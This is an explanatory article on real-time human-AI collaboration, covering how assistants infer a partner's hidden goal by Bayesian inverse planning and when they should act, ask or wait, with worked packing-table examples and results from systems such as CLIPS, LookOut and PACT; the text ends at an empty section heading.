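# Real-time human-AI collaboration: inferring a partner's intent and acting as the partner expects

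## What is mixed-initiative collaboration, and where do the partners misread each other?

Mixed-initiative collaboration is joint work between a person and a machine in which either may start, take over or hand back parts of the task. Researchers study it in robots that search collapsed buildings with a remote operator, in robotic arms that help disabled people eat, and in writing software where language-model agents discuss a draft with its author. The field draws on human-computer interaction, robotics and automated planning, the branch of AI that deals with choosing sequences of actions. Much of the research tries to help the machine work out what the person is trying to do, often without an explicit instruction, and to help the person anticipate what the machine will do next.

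The term "mixed-initiative" dates to 1970, when J. R. Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin's survey and taxonomy of human-robot teams, traces this history and quotes James Allen's later definition: "a flexible interaction strategy" in which each agent contributes what it can do best. In the most general cases, Allen added, the agents' roles are "not determined in advance, but opportunistically negotiated" while they work on the problem. His account appeared in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. Marti Hearst's introduction discussed the idea in the context of a series of public debates over whether software should automate everything a user needs or leave control with the user.

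Recent papers use the term in much the same way. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) places the approach between full automation and full user control, and *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) defines it by control that shifts with context and capability. *DocuTeam* (2026), which describes a system where several agents discuss a document with its writer, distinguishes a collaborator from a passive respondent by whether it takes initiative.

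### Between a tool and a delegate

In robotics, one extreme is teleoperation, in which an operator steers the robot as a tool. The other is supervisory control, in which the robot carries out the whole task while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, put shared control between the two and note that people grow bored and negligent as supervisors. In their design, the robot decides at every time step whether to follow the operator's command, seize control or relinquish it.

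Jiang and Arkin split a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and count an element as mixed-initiative only if each partner may seize it from the other. Dividing the labour is not enough, so several systems whose designers called them mixed-initiative fail the test. In one search-and-rescue team, the robot looked for victims while the operator drove, and neither ever took over the other's job. MAPGEN, the planner that ground staff used for the Mars Exploration Rovers, acted only when the user triggered a planning operation. Only one system in their survey shared all three elements, and most of those that shared any shared just one, typically the robot's motion.

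For example, a person might be packing either a first-aid kit or a tool kit while a robot fetches items from shelves. Bandages belong only in the first-aid kit, a wrench only in the tool kit, and tape in both. The robot would be a tool if the person drove it by joystick, and the person would be delegating if they placed an order and left. In mixed-initiative collaboration, the robot may set off for an item unasked, the person may send it back, and either may take over an errand the other has begun. The two share planning and execution, but the person chooses the kit. Most research on assistance assumes this arrangement.

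The collaboration is also *online*, meaning that the AI infers its partner's intent and chooses its actions during the task, and each new observation can change what it does next. An offline planner, by contrast, works out its responses before the task starts. In *NOPA* (2023), a method for household assistants, the helper re-estimates the person's goal at every step from everything the person has done so far. An AI working online has to act on incomplete evidence. If the robot waits until the person reaches for the wrench, it can be sure which kit is on the table, but it is too late to bring the wrench.

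### A decision problem with a hidden goal

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines the standard terms that planning research uses to describe such a task, and applies them to systems that work around people. A *state* is the set of relevant facts at one moment, such as what is in the box, where the robot stands and what it is holding. An *action* changes some of those facts and may require others to be true first. For example, the robot must be at the right shelf before it can lift the wrench. A *goal* specifies only some of the facts. The tool-kit goal requires tape and a wrench in the box, but the robot can end up anywhere. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The *cost-to-go* is the expected cost of reaching the goal from the current state. Suppose that each kit needs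 only two items and each trip to fetch an item costs 1. Once the tape is in the box, the cost-to-go is 1 whichever kit it is, but the remaining trip is different for each kit.

If the kit were known, the robot could use ordinary planning to choose what to fetch. Because it isn't, the planning problem has to include the goal as an unknown. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses x for the visible state of the world, g for the person's goal, u for the person's action and a for the system's action. V_g(x) is the cost-to-go from x if the goal is g. The full state is the pair (x, g), but the system can observe only x, which makes the task a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it, and "partially observable"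 means that the decision-maker cannot see all of that state.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) named the special case in which only the goal is hidden a hidden-goal Markov decision process. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* describes it as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, that share the same states. In each episode, the assistant faces one of these problems without being told which. Any earlier action may be evidence of the goal, so the assistant must use the whole history of what the person has done. For example, the assistant might see the same open box with tape inside at ten o'clock on two mornings, although on one of them the person had started towards the wrench shelf and turned back. The *belief*, written b(g), summarises the person's history of actions as a probability for each goal.

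The robot uses its belief about the person's goal to decide what to fetch. Suppose four out of five recent kits were first-aid kits, and today the person has put only tape in the box. Tape fits both kits equally well, so the belief stays at 0.8 for the first-aid kit and 0.2 for the tool kit. Fetching bandages first takes 1.2 trips on average, because the robot has to make a second trip in the one case out of five where the person needs a wrench. Fetching the wrench first takes 1.8. The robot should therefore fetch the bandages, even though it will be wrong one time in five.

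This is easy with two kits but hard in general, even when only the goal is hidden. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has only one possible outcome. No known algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems stays fast as the problems grow. The proof relies on a partner who acts at random and reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. Fern and colleagues note that realistic partners are rarely like that, which is why approximate methods may still work.

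The formal problem also makes assumptions about the person. Javdani and colleagues assume the goal is fixed for the whole task and model a user who acts without considering the robot's help. Fern and colleagues have the two sides take turns and draw the goal from a finite list. All of these assumptions may fail at the packing table. The person may switch kits halfway, or leave the tape alone because the robot seems to be getting it, and then the robot can't infer what the box is for from the person ignoring the tape.

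### Three models and two gaps

The system cannot directly observe the person's goal, and the person cannot directly observe how the system plans, so a description of their collaboration needs three models. The first is the system's own model of the task, which contains the facts, actions, costs and goal it plans with. The second is the person's model of the task, which guides what the person does. The third is the person's model of the system, meaning what the person believes its goal, abilities and information to be. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, bases its planning framework on these three models. The system has direct access only to its own model and must estimate the other two.

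The *intent gap* is the difference between what the system believes the person is pursuing and the person's actual goal, or their actual plan if how they reach the goal matters. The *expectation gap* is the difference between the plan the system executes and the plan the person expects, given what they believe about the system. Several plans may count as expected, so Sreedharan and colleagues measure the distance from the executed plan to the nearest expected one and base their explicability score on that distance.

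The earlier case of the robot that brought bandages for a tool kit is an example of the intent gap. The robot was working properly, its belief was reasonable, and it made the best choice available, but the person still had to set the bandages aside and wait for a wrench. Better evidence would have helped, but asking the person to state the goal does not fully solve the problem. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), which deals with present-day software agents, describes goals in ordinary language as intuitive to give but often ambiguous. If a request mentions Peter Clark, for example, the agent has to ask which Peter Clark the user means or pick the one in the user's own discipline.

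People also leave out requirements that they assume will be met anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) analyses subgoals that a user never mentions because, in the user's own model, every route to the goal passes through them. Suppose a person asks for a first-aid kit and doesn't mention checking the bandages' expiry dates, because the only route they know to the bandages passes a desk where a colleague checks them. The robot knows of a second stock at the back of the store and fetches unchecked bandages from there, so it pursues the right goal but misses part of the person's intent.

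To illustrate the expectation gap, suppose the person is packing a first-aid kit and the robot correctly assigns this a probability close to 1. A pallet blocks the aisle to the bandages, and the best remaining route runs past the tools. Only the robot has detected the pallet, so when the person sees it heading for the wrenches, they conclude that it has the wrong kit in mind and call it back. Chakraborti and colleagues use a disaster-response version, in which a commander outside a building has a map from before the collapse, while the robot inside knows which passages rubble has closed. The best plan in the robot's model then looks wrong on the commander's map. The plan the commander expects may be impossible, so the robot cannot always close the gap by doing what the person expects.

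An expectation gap can also open because the person didn't see what the robot did. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, study a person and a robot who must sort cubes from two tables into two boxes, with each table's cubes in a separate box. While the person is at the far table, the robot may put a cube from the near table into either box, or do nothing. If the boxes are opaque, the person comes back not knowing which box is right for the cube in hand. In the model, the person knows the task and what the robot can do, and is missing only what happened while they were away. The same gap opens at the packing table whenever the person turns away while the robot drops something into one of two closed boxes.

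Closing one gap does not close the other. In the blocked-aisle case, the intent gap is nearly closed, but the person is still surprised. Conversely, suppose a person has worked with the robot for months and knows that after tape, with no other clue, it goes for bandages. This morning the kit is a tool kit. The person foresees every step as the robot brings bandages, so the robot's plan matches the expected plan but serves the wrong goal.

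In practice the two gaps often occur together, because people tend to expect that a helper has understood them. Someone who assumes that the robot has read the order sheet will find bandages for a tool kit both useless and baffling. The person's surprise alone does not show which model is wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues trace the question "why not a different plan?" to two possible sources, the person's wrong picture of the robot or the robot's wrong estimate of the person. Explaining the pallet corrects the person's picture, but the robot cannot correct its own estimate by explaining its reasoning, because that reasoning relies on the same estimate. They propose that the robot explain first and, if the person is still unsatisfied, conclude that it has misjudged the person and look for more information. That conclusion may be wrong, because an explanation can also fail by being too long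 to follow, a risk they acknowledge when they ask for concise explanations. A robot that has misread the kit also spends the whole explanation on the wrong problem, so it is better off if it can detect the mistake from what the person does.

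## How can a system infer what its partner is trying to do?

To notice that it has assumed the wrong kit, the robot has to infer the kit from the person's movements. Researchers call this *plan recognition*. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes it as the reverse of planning, which looks for actions that achieve a given goal. The observer sees some of the actions and has to infer the goal and the rest of the plan.

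Much of the later discussion started from *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986). In *Plan Recognition*, Kautz distinguishes "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that the person is acting to be understood, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer can't assume this. Working out why someone is walking to a shelf is usually keyhole recognition, while interpreting an instruction they give a robot is intended recognition. Most early methods matched observed actions against a library of plans, so they could recognise only the plans in that library.

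Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner. Their first version, from 2009, kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained every observed action, which works only if the person is perfectly efficient. In their example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid heads for one of six destinations, but its path fits no shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method rules out all six. The 2010 version ranks the goals instead. For each goal, it compares the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions with the most efficient plan that doesn't. The more efficient the first plan is relative to the second, the better the goal explains the actions. As the agent wanders along the same path, the ranking changes, then settles on the right destination by the eleventh step.

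Cognitive scientists had arrived at a similar method while studying how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer assumes others plan more or less rationally, then uses Bayes' rule to work back from their actions to their goals. In three experiments, participants watched animations of agents moving through simple mazes and judged the agent's goal while it moved, judged it in retrospect, or predicted what the agent would do next. In this simplified setting, the judgements fitted an approximately rational inference. This *inverse planning* is now a standard way to build the belief b(g) that an assistant acts on.

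### From one step to a probability

When the person takes action u in state x, the system multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have taken that action. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new b(g) = b(g) × P(u | x, g) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all goals)

The difficult term is P(u | x, g), because it needs a model of how people act. The usual choice is the *Boltzmann model*, in which an action becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

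P(u | x, g) = exp(−β × Q_g(x, u)) ÷ (the sum of exp(−β × Q_g(x, u′)) over every available action u′)

Here Q_g(x, u) is the total cost of taking action u now and then finishing at the lowest possible cost. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the lower-cost action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never take a detour.

Suppose the bandages are four steps to the person's left, the wrench is four steps to the right, and a route's cost is its number of steps. Someone packing a first-aid kit walks 4 steps in total if they step left first, and 6 if they step right first, because they then have to walk five steps back to the bandages. For someone packing a tool kit, these totals are reversed. At β = 1, someone packing a first-aid kit steps left with probability exp(−4) ÷ (exp(−4) + exp(−6)), or 0.88, and someone packing a tool kit does so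 with probability 0.12.

If the two kits were equally likely beforehand, one step to the left raises the belief in the first-aid kit to 0.88. The difference in cost is still 2 at the next position, so a second step to the left raises the belief to 0.98. At β = 0.5, the same two steps raise it only to 0.73 and then 0.88. In general, each step to the left multiplies the odds of the first-aid kit by exp(2β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.5.

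The robot's inference also depends on its starting belief. If it starts with the earlier belief of 0.8 that the goal is the first-aid kit, a single step right at β = 1 lowers that belief to 0.35. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) bases its starting belief on the layout of the scene and assumes that people are more likely to choose nearby goals.

Javdani and colleagues use the related *maximum-entropy model*, developed by Brian Ziebart and others. In this model, the probability of a whole sequence of actions falls exponentially with the sequence's cost, which Ziebart showed minimises the worst-case prediction error. The Boltzmann formula above scores a step by only the lowest-cost way to finish afterwards, whereas the maximum-entropy model counts every way to finish. It therefore gives a higher score to a step that leaves many good routes open than to one that leaves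 a single route of the same cost.

Ramírez and Geffner point out that their method can misjudge how likely an action is because it considers only the optimal plans for a goal. If a goal has four optimal plans and just one contains the observed action, their formula treats the action as equally likely to happen or not, although the true odds are three to one against it. They consider this acceptable when good plans are much more likely than poor ones. Javdani and colleagues also use only the optimal route for robot arms, because an arm can move in infinitely many ways and they can't sum over all of them.

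### Keeping up with the person

The formula needs Q_g for every goal, and computing each value requires solving a planning problem. Ramírez and Geffner call a planner twice per goal. In one of their tests, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and the observer must infer the word. With half the actions visible, an optimal planner took 1,423 seconds per problem on average. A fast greedy planner took 53 seconds, but it ranked the true word among the most likely only 54% of the time, against 100% for the optimal planner. Even 53 seconds is too long at the packing table, because the person would have fetched the wrench by then.

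*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) saves time by assuming that people don't plan all the way to their goal. It models a person who plans part of the way, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again. The person's planning effort varies at random, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely.

The *sequential inverse plan search* algorithm samples a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the person moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. It calls the planner only for a hypothesis whose plan has run out or didn't allow for the new situation, so most steps need little new planning. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, it discards low-weight hypotheses and duplicates high-weight ones. An optional step can bring back a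 discarded goal if the person later gets close to it.

Sequential inverse plan search was compared with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates action probabilities across the whole problem before it starts. In a maze with three gems, locked doors and single-use keys, this baseline spent 3,326 seconds preparing and did no better than guessing. Sequential inverse plan search needed 3.3 seconds to start and under a second per step, and ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases. On a taxi problem with only 125 states, the baseline was faster, and three quarters of the way through it was right 92% of the time, compared with 67% for sequential inverse plan search. On the largest problem, a simulated cyberattack with 20 possible goals, sequential inverse plan search averaged 28 seconds per step. It can follow a task as it happens, but it isn't always fast enough to keep up with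 a person's movements.

Four years later, several of the same researchers introduced CLIPS in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024). CLIPS is an assistant that infers goals from both actions and speech. It keeps the Boltzmann model but takes a different shortcut, searching only around the current state and reusing cost estimates from the previous search. In a maze like the one above, this ran close to real time on most steps. In a household simulator, the search was either too slow or too unstable, so the researchers replaced it with a hand-written formula that counts the items and movements still needed. CLIPS also checks every goal instead of sampling, which is practical because its test problems have 4 to 12 goals.

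### What the person says

CLIPS treats both movement and instructions as evidence of a person's goal. It models the person as having a goal and working out a joint plan for both partners. At each step, the person may decide to speak, in which case they look some number of steps ahead in the plan and pick out a few actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. Those actions form a command in a simple formal language, which a language model, given a dozen or more worked examples, turns into an English sentence.

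CLIPS infers the goal by running this process backwards. For each possible goal, it lists the commands that the person might have drawn from the joint plan. The language model then gives the probability that each command would have produced the sentence the person said. CLIPS adds up these probabilities, weighting each by how likely the command was under the plan, and multiplies the goal's probability by the total. It also multiplies by the probability of the person's movement given that goal. The language model only scores how well a sentence fits a command and doesn't choose the goal. The small base models that the researchers used in 2024 were adequate for this scoring.

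At the packing table, the person might step left and say "pass me the roll". Bandages and tape both come in rolls, so suppose someone packing a first-aid kit is three times as likely to say this. If both goals start out equally likely, the probability that the person is packing the first-aid kit would be 0.75 given the sentence alone, 0.88 given the step alone, and 0.96 given both.

The tests used 30 problems in the maze, where the person wants one of four gems, and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks such as laying a table. Many instructions were ambiguous or incomplete. In one problem, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, and their path so far shows which one they need. In another, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives without saying how many.

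Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with versions that used only actions or only language, and with a literal assistant that followed the words without considering the goal. In the maze, they also compared it with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. A hundred people also judged the maze problems.

| Method | Maze: probability given to true goal | Maze: share of chosen help that was right | VirtualHome: probability given to true goal | VirtualHome: share of chosen help that was right |
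|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Literal (efficient version in the maze) | – | 0.65 | – | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – |

No method could assign the true goal a probability of 1 in every problem, because some problems leave several goals equally plausible. Plans were 68% longer with the actions-only assistant than with CLIPS in the maze, and 30% longer in VirtualHome.

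These figures overstate how much speech matters in online collaboration. In the main tests, the assistants stopped updating their beliefs once the person had given the instructions. When they could keep watching, the actions-only assistant's share of right choices in the maze rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS. In VirtualHome, its plans were slightly shorter on average than those of the online CLIPS, which had one livelock, where assistant and partner kept reacting to each other without finishing. The partner was also simulated and followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, which real people may not do.

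The GPT-4V result is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers tested an early public preview and showed it only the last frame of each animation, without worked examples. The model reasoned sensibly about keys and doors but misread the picture, inventing labels and failing to see which gems were behind which doors. The test therefore showed weak spatial perception more than an inability to reason about goals.

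*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports a newer comparison on MMToM-QA, a benchmark of 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for an object. Its method, which combines a language model with inverse planning, was more accurate overall than the other text-based methods, including GPT-4 alone. Its advantage was largest on questions where the person's belief about an object's location had changed. GPT-4 is an old model too, so neither comparison shows whether today's models still benefit from an explicit inverse planner.

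### Why the robot must ignore its own moves

In shared work, the robot causes some of what happens, so it can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the person wants the first-aid kit, and steers a shared cart one step left, toward the kit. If it scores that step as though the person had chosen it, the probability rises to 0.92 at β = 1, and to 0.99 after another step, even though the person hasn't touched anything. The higher probability then leads the robot to keep steering left.

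A programmer can unknowingly build a system that treats its own movements as the person's. Javdani and colleagues explain that many goal-prediction methods save time by comparing only where the motion began with where it is now. That is harmless if the person makes every movement. But when a robot helps to move the arm, the arm's current position partly reflects the robot's prediction, so the method raises the probability of goals it already rated as likely. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying only the probabilities of the person's joystick inputs, each calculated from the arm's position when the person gave that input. The robot's movements still change that position, but they don't count as evidence of what the person wants.

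A subtler version of this problem arises in CLIPS, because its modelled person also plans the assistant's actions. If the assistant has stood still, it might infer that standing still was part of the person's plan, and therefore that the person's goal requires no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that earlier work on cooperation updated beliefs in this way. An outside observer would be right to count both partners' actions, since both may reveal the shared plan.

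The assistant, however, chose its own actions, so CLIPS treats them as interventions. It uses the "do-operator" from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which cuts the link between an action and its usual causes. The formula then uses the probability of the person's action alone under the plan, instead of the probability of both partners' actions, but still includes the effects of the assistant's actions on the world. The same result can be justified more simply, because the assistant isn't following the plan in the person's head and its actions therefore can't show what that plan is.

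Both treatments leave an indirect version of the problem unsolved. If the robot pushes the cart left and the person goes along with it out of politeness, the person's input reflects the robot's guess. Javdani and colleagues' model assumes the user ignores the robot, so the method would count that input as evidence that the person wants the bandages. Correcting this requires a model of how the person responds to help.

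### Where the inference goes wrong

A wrong β makes the robot too sure or too hesitant. If the person acts with β = 0.5 and the robot assumes 1, two steps left raise the robot's confidence to 0.98 when the evidence supports only 0.88. Among people who have taken those two steps, the robot will then be wrong about one time in eight, although its estimate implies one time in fifty. The right β also depends on the units of cost, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. A value tuned for one task may therefore not suit another.

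A system can instead treat β as unknown and infer it along with the goal. CLIPS considers 33 values between 1/8 and 32 and updates their probabilities as the person acts. At the packing table, if β = 1 and β = 0.5 start out equally likely, two steps left give a probability of 0.94, between the two earlier answers. Someone still has to choose the starting probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a different set for VirtualHome because people's actions in those problems were less efficient.

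Leaving a goal off the list is worse, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals. For example, a person might be packing a camping kit that isn't on the robot's list, with the lantern on the left, beyond the bandages. By the time they reach the bandages, the robot is more than 99% sure that they are packing the first-aid kit. It stays that sure when they walk past, because each further step is an equally large detour under both known kits. If the robot is also uncertain about β, its confidence will fall, because walking past the bandages suggests that the person is less efficient than it had assumed, but it still can't infer that they are heading for the lantern.

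The 2020 paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledges this limitation. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes a remedy in which the system uses the scene it observes to come up with new goals, then tests them with inverse planning. In its version of the block-stacking task, when an agent has put "i" on "n", the system considers "pink", even though nobody had listed the word. A similar system might consider a camping kit when the person picks up the lantern. It would probably guess too late if the early steps looked like those of a familiar goal.

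Systematic error is the hardest of the three problems. The Boltzmann model allows for random slips, which tend to cancel out over time, but as *NIPE* notes, it doesn't account for other ways in which people are only approximately rational. Suppose the person wants the wrench but wrongly believes that it is on the left. Every step they take is evidence that they want the first-aid kit, so the robot becomes more confident in the wrong goal the longer it watches. A lower β would slow this but not reverse it. Baker and colleagues avoided the issue in their experiments by assuming that the agent could see everything in the maze, though they sketched a broader model in which the observer infers beliefs as well as goals.

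Sequential inverse plan search partly addresses this problem by modelling one source of consistent error, people's limited ability to plan ahead. In one maze, the agent walks past a key it needs and has to go back. The Boltzmann baseline treats the return as a plausible slip and still rates the wrong gem as the more likely goal. Sequential inverse plan search infers that the agent has made a new plan and switches to the right gem. In a pilot study, eight people judged ten recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's and at 0.51 with the baseline's. Eight people are too few to establish how observers in general reason, but the gap is large.

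This kind of goal inference works only if the observer has roughly the right idea of how the person plans. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020) lists this among the reviewers' main concerns, together with the assumption that actions always have predictable effects. In the paper's robustness tests, three quarters of the way through recordings of five real people, the algorithm ranked the right goal first in 79% of maze cases and 73% of block-stacking cases. But when simulated block-stackers used a cruder rule of thumb for judging their distance from the goal, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. The researchers attribute part of this drop to the near-random behaviour that the cruder rule produces. CLIPS failed similarly in the one maze problem where it inferred the wrong goal. The person's actions were inefficient for the true goal,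 and the assistant confidently gave the wrong help.

A system can also learn the link between behaviour and intent from data, without its designer specifying how people plan. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews both approaches. Bayesian methods are easier to interpret, but they depend heavily on the designer's modelling choices and starting probabilities. Neural networks can capture more complicated patterns and are often more accurate than basic Bayesian models, but they need a lot of data, and good data on people working with robots is hard to collect. For example, a network trained on a year of one person's packing sessions might learn that the person always tries the wrong shelf first, but only if someone had recorded which kit was being packed each time.

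## When should the system act, ask or wait?

If the robot is 73% sure that the person is packing a first-aid kit, it still has to choose whether to fetch the bandages, ask, or wait until it has seen more. Horvitz proposed the standard rule for this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Under this rule, a system should step in only if doing so has a higher expected value for the user than holding back.

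### Two thresholds

The rule starts from four outcomes. The user either has the goal in question or doesn't, and the system either acts or waits. The designer gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence so far, then:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

expected utility of waiting = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

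Acting becomes more attractive as p rises. At the threshold p*, the two options are equally good, and solving for p gives:

p* = C ÷ (C + M)

Here C is the utility lost by giving unwanted help, u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal), and M is the utility lost by missing a chance to help, u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal). If the two losses are equal, the system should act whenever p is above 0.5. If unwanted help loses three times as much as a missed chance, the system should act only when p is above 0.75.

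Horvitz then added a third option, asking. Asking is usually worse than helping if the user wants the help, and usually better if they don't. When both are true and questions aren't too disruptive, there are two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting.

At the packing table, suppose the robot can reach only the bandages, so the best it can do for someone packing a tool kit is to stay out of the way. These utilities are illustrative:

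| Robot's choice | Person wants bandages | Person doesn't | Expected utility at belief p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the bandages | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8p |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.1p |

If the robot couldn't ask, it would fetch the bandages at any belief above 0.57. When it can ask, it waits below 0.36, asks between 0.36 and 0.79, and fetches above 0.79. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the robot's belief was 0.73 after the person's first step to the left and 0.88 after the second. It should therefore ask after one step but go straight to the shelf after two. A robot that wrongly assumed β = 1 would reach 0.88 after one step and skip the question.

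Suppose the person is counting tablets, and an interruption lowers the value of the outcome by a further 0.1, whatever their answer. The robot should then ask only between 0.50 and 0.64, so at 0.73 it fetches the bandages without asking. If this further reduction reaches 0.15, the robot should never ask. But someone who is concentrating may also mind unwanted bandages more, as Horvitz points out. If those were worth 0 instead of 0.2, the upper threshold would rise from 0.64 to 0.72. Waiting is worse for a person who wants help and is in a hurry, so hurry lowers the threshold for stepping in.

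### LookOut

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an assistant for scheduling meetings in Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, a classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns to separate two classes of text by weighting their features. It was first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or acted. When it acted, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct.

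The utilities came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. A designer can also change the utilities by making mistakes less disruptive, as several of Horvitz's twelve design principles aim to do. When LookOut couldn't identify a time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing an hour. If the user ignored a question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help. Users could also dismiss LookOut with a word or start it with a click. When mistakes are this easy to dismiss, a system can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

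LookOut also delayed its offers until the user was likely to have read the message. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar tools. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut used this curve as its default. It could also fit a curve to each user's habits, following another of the principles, that a system should keep learning from the people it works with. Horvitz did not compare LookOut with a version that lacked the thresholds, so the paper does not show how much they help.

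### Which questions are worth asking

Horvitz's rule assigns the same pair of utilities to every question, but some questions are more useful than others. A question is worthless if no answer would change what the system does next, however uncertain the system is. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Mitigation and Intent Inference*, applied this idea to a drone that takes spoken commands in a mock rescue. If the person tells it to collect medicine from "the box" and there are several boxes, the drone first settles which one the person means, because the whole route depends on it. It then searches for routes and notes which uncertain obstacles each route would have to pass through. The drone never asks about obstacles that can't affect its choice of route.

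The drone also plans the order of its questions. Each interruption carries a penalty of 10 points, plus 1 point for each obstacle the drone asks about. Asking about two obstacles together totals 12 points, while asking about them separately totals up to 22, so the drone should ask about one obstacle alone only if the answer has at least a 91% chance of making the second question unnecessary. The planner compares all such sequences and picks the one with the lowest expected penalty.

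In real flights with three different commands, this drone asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, while a version that asked about every uncertainty asked 2.7. Both always succeeded. A version that never asked succeeded a third of the time, because it flew to the nearest box whenever the command didn't specify one. Three commands are very few, but 25 simulated scenarios gave a similar result, with 57% fewer questions and no loss of success.

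If a robot works with the same person for days, an answer can also save it from asking again. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, study this in simulated homes. PACT stands for Proactive Asking for Continual Task Assistance, and it settles the person's intent before their concrete need:

1. The robot combines what it sees with its record of earlier days, lists possible intents and filters out the unlikely ones.
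2. It decides whether to ask about the intent, and if it asks, it uses the answer.
3. It lists concrete needs that fit the intent, such as a particular object, and filters those.
4. It decides whether to ask about the need, then acts and records what happened.

The robot has a daily limit on questions, and once it reaches that limit it has to act on its best guess. Asking questions in the right order avoids wasting them. At the packing table, for example, the robot should establish that the kit is a first-aid kit before it asks which size of bandage the person wants.

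The main version of PACT learns when to ask through reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. When it doesn't ask, it earns 1 if that was the right choice and −1 if it wasn't. Each question carries a penalty of c, so a necessary question earns 1 − c and an unnecessary one earns −c. For a single decision, these rewards imply that the robot should ask if its chance of being right without asking is below (2 − c) ÷ 3, a threshold like Horvitz's. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 60%.

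He and colleagues tested eight ways of deciding when to ask, with ten simulated people in five homes. The versions that could ask generally inferred both intents and needs better than those that couldn't. The advantage was clearest on the harder tasks, where the robot saw only a video of the first of five activities and had to work out how to help with the rest. Two versions that learned from penalties for questions and errors made the best use of their questions. They often asked a lot at first and less as they gathered information about the person. A version prompted with two worked examples asked most often. It was good at identifying concrete needs but weaker on intents.

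These results probably make asking look better than it would be with real people, because the simulated person always answers correctly and never gets annoyed. However, the study's efficiency measure penalizes questions heavily, because it divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 70% of the time without asking scores 0.70. One that asks at every fourth step must be right 87.5% of the time to match that score, and one that asks at every second step can't match it even with perfect accuracy. The penalty is also the same for every question, whether the robot is about to fetch the wrong tape or the wrong medicine.

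### Predicting the right moment

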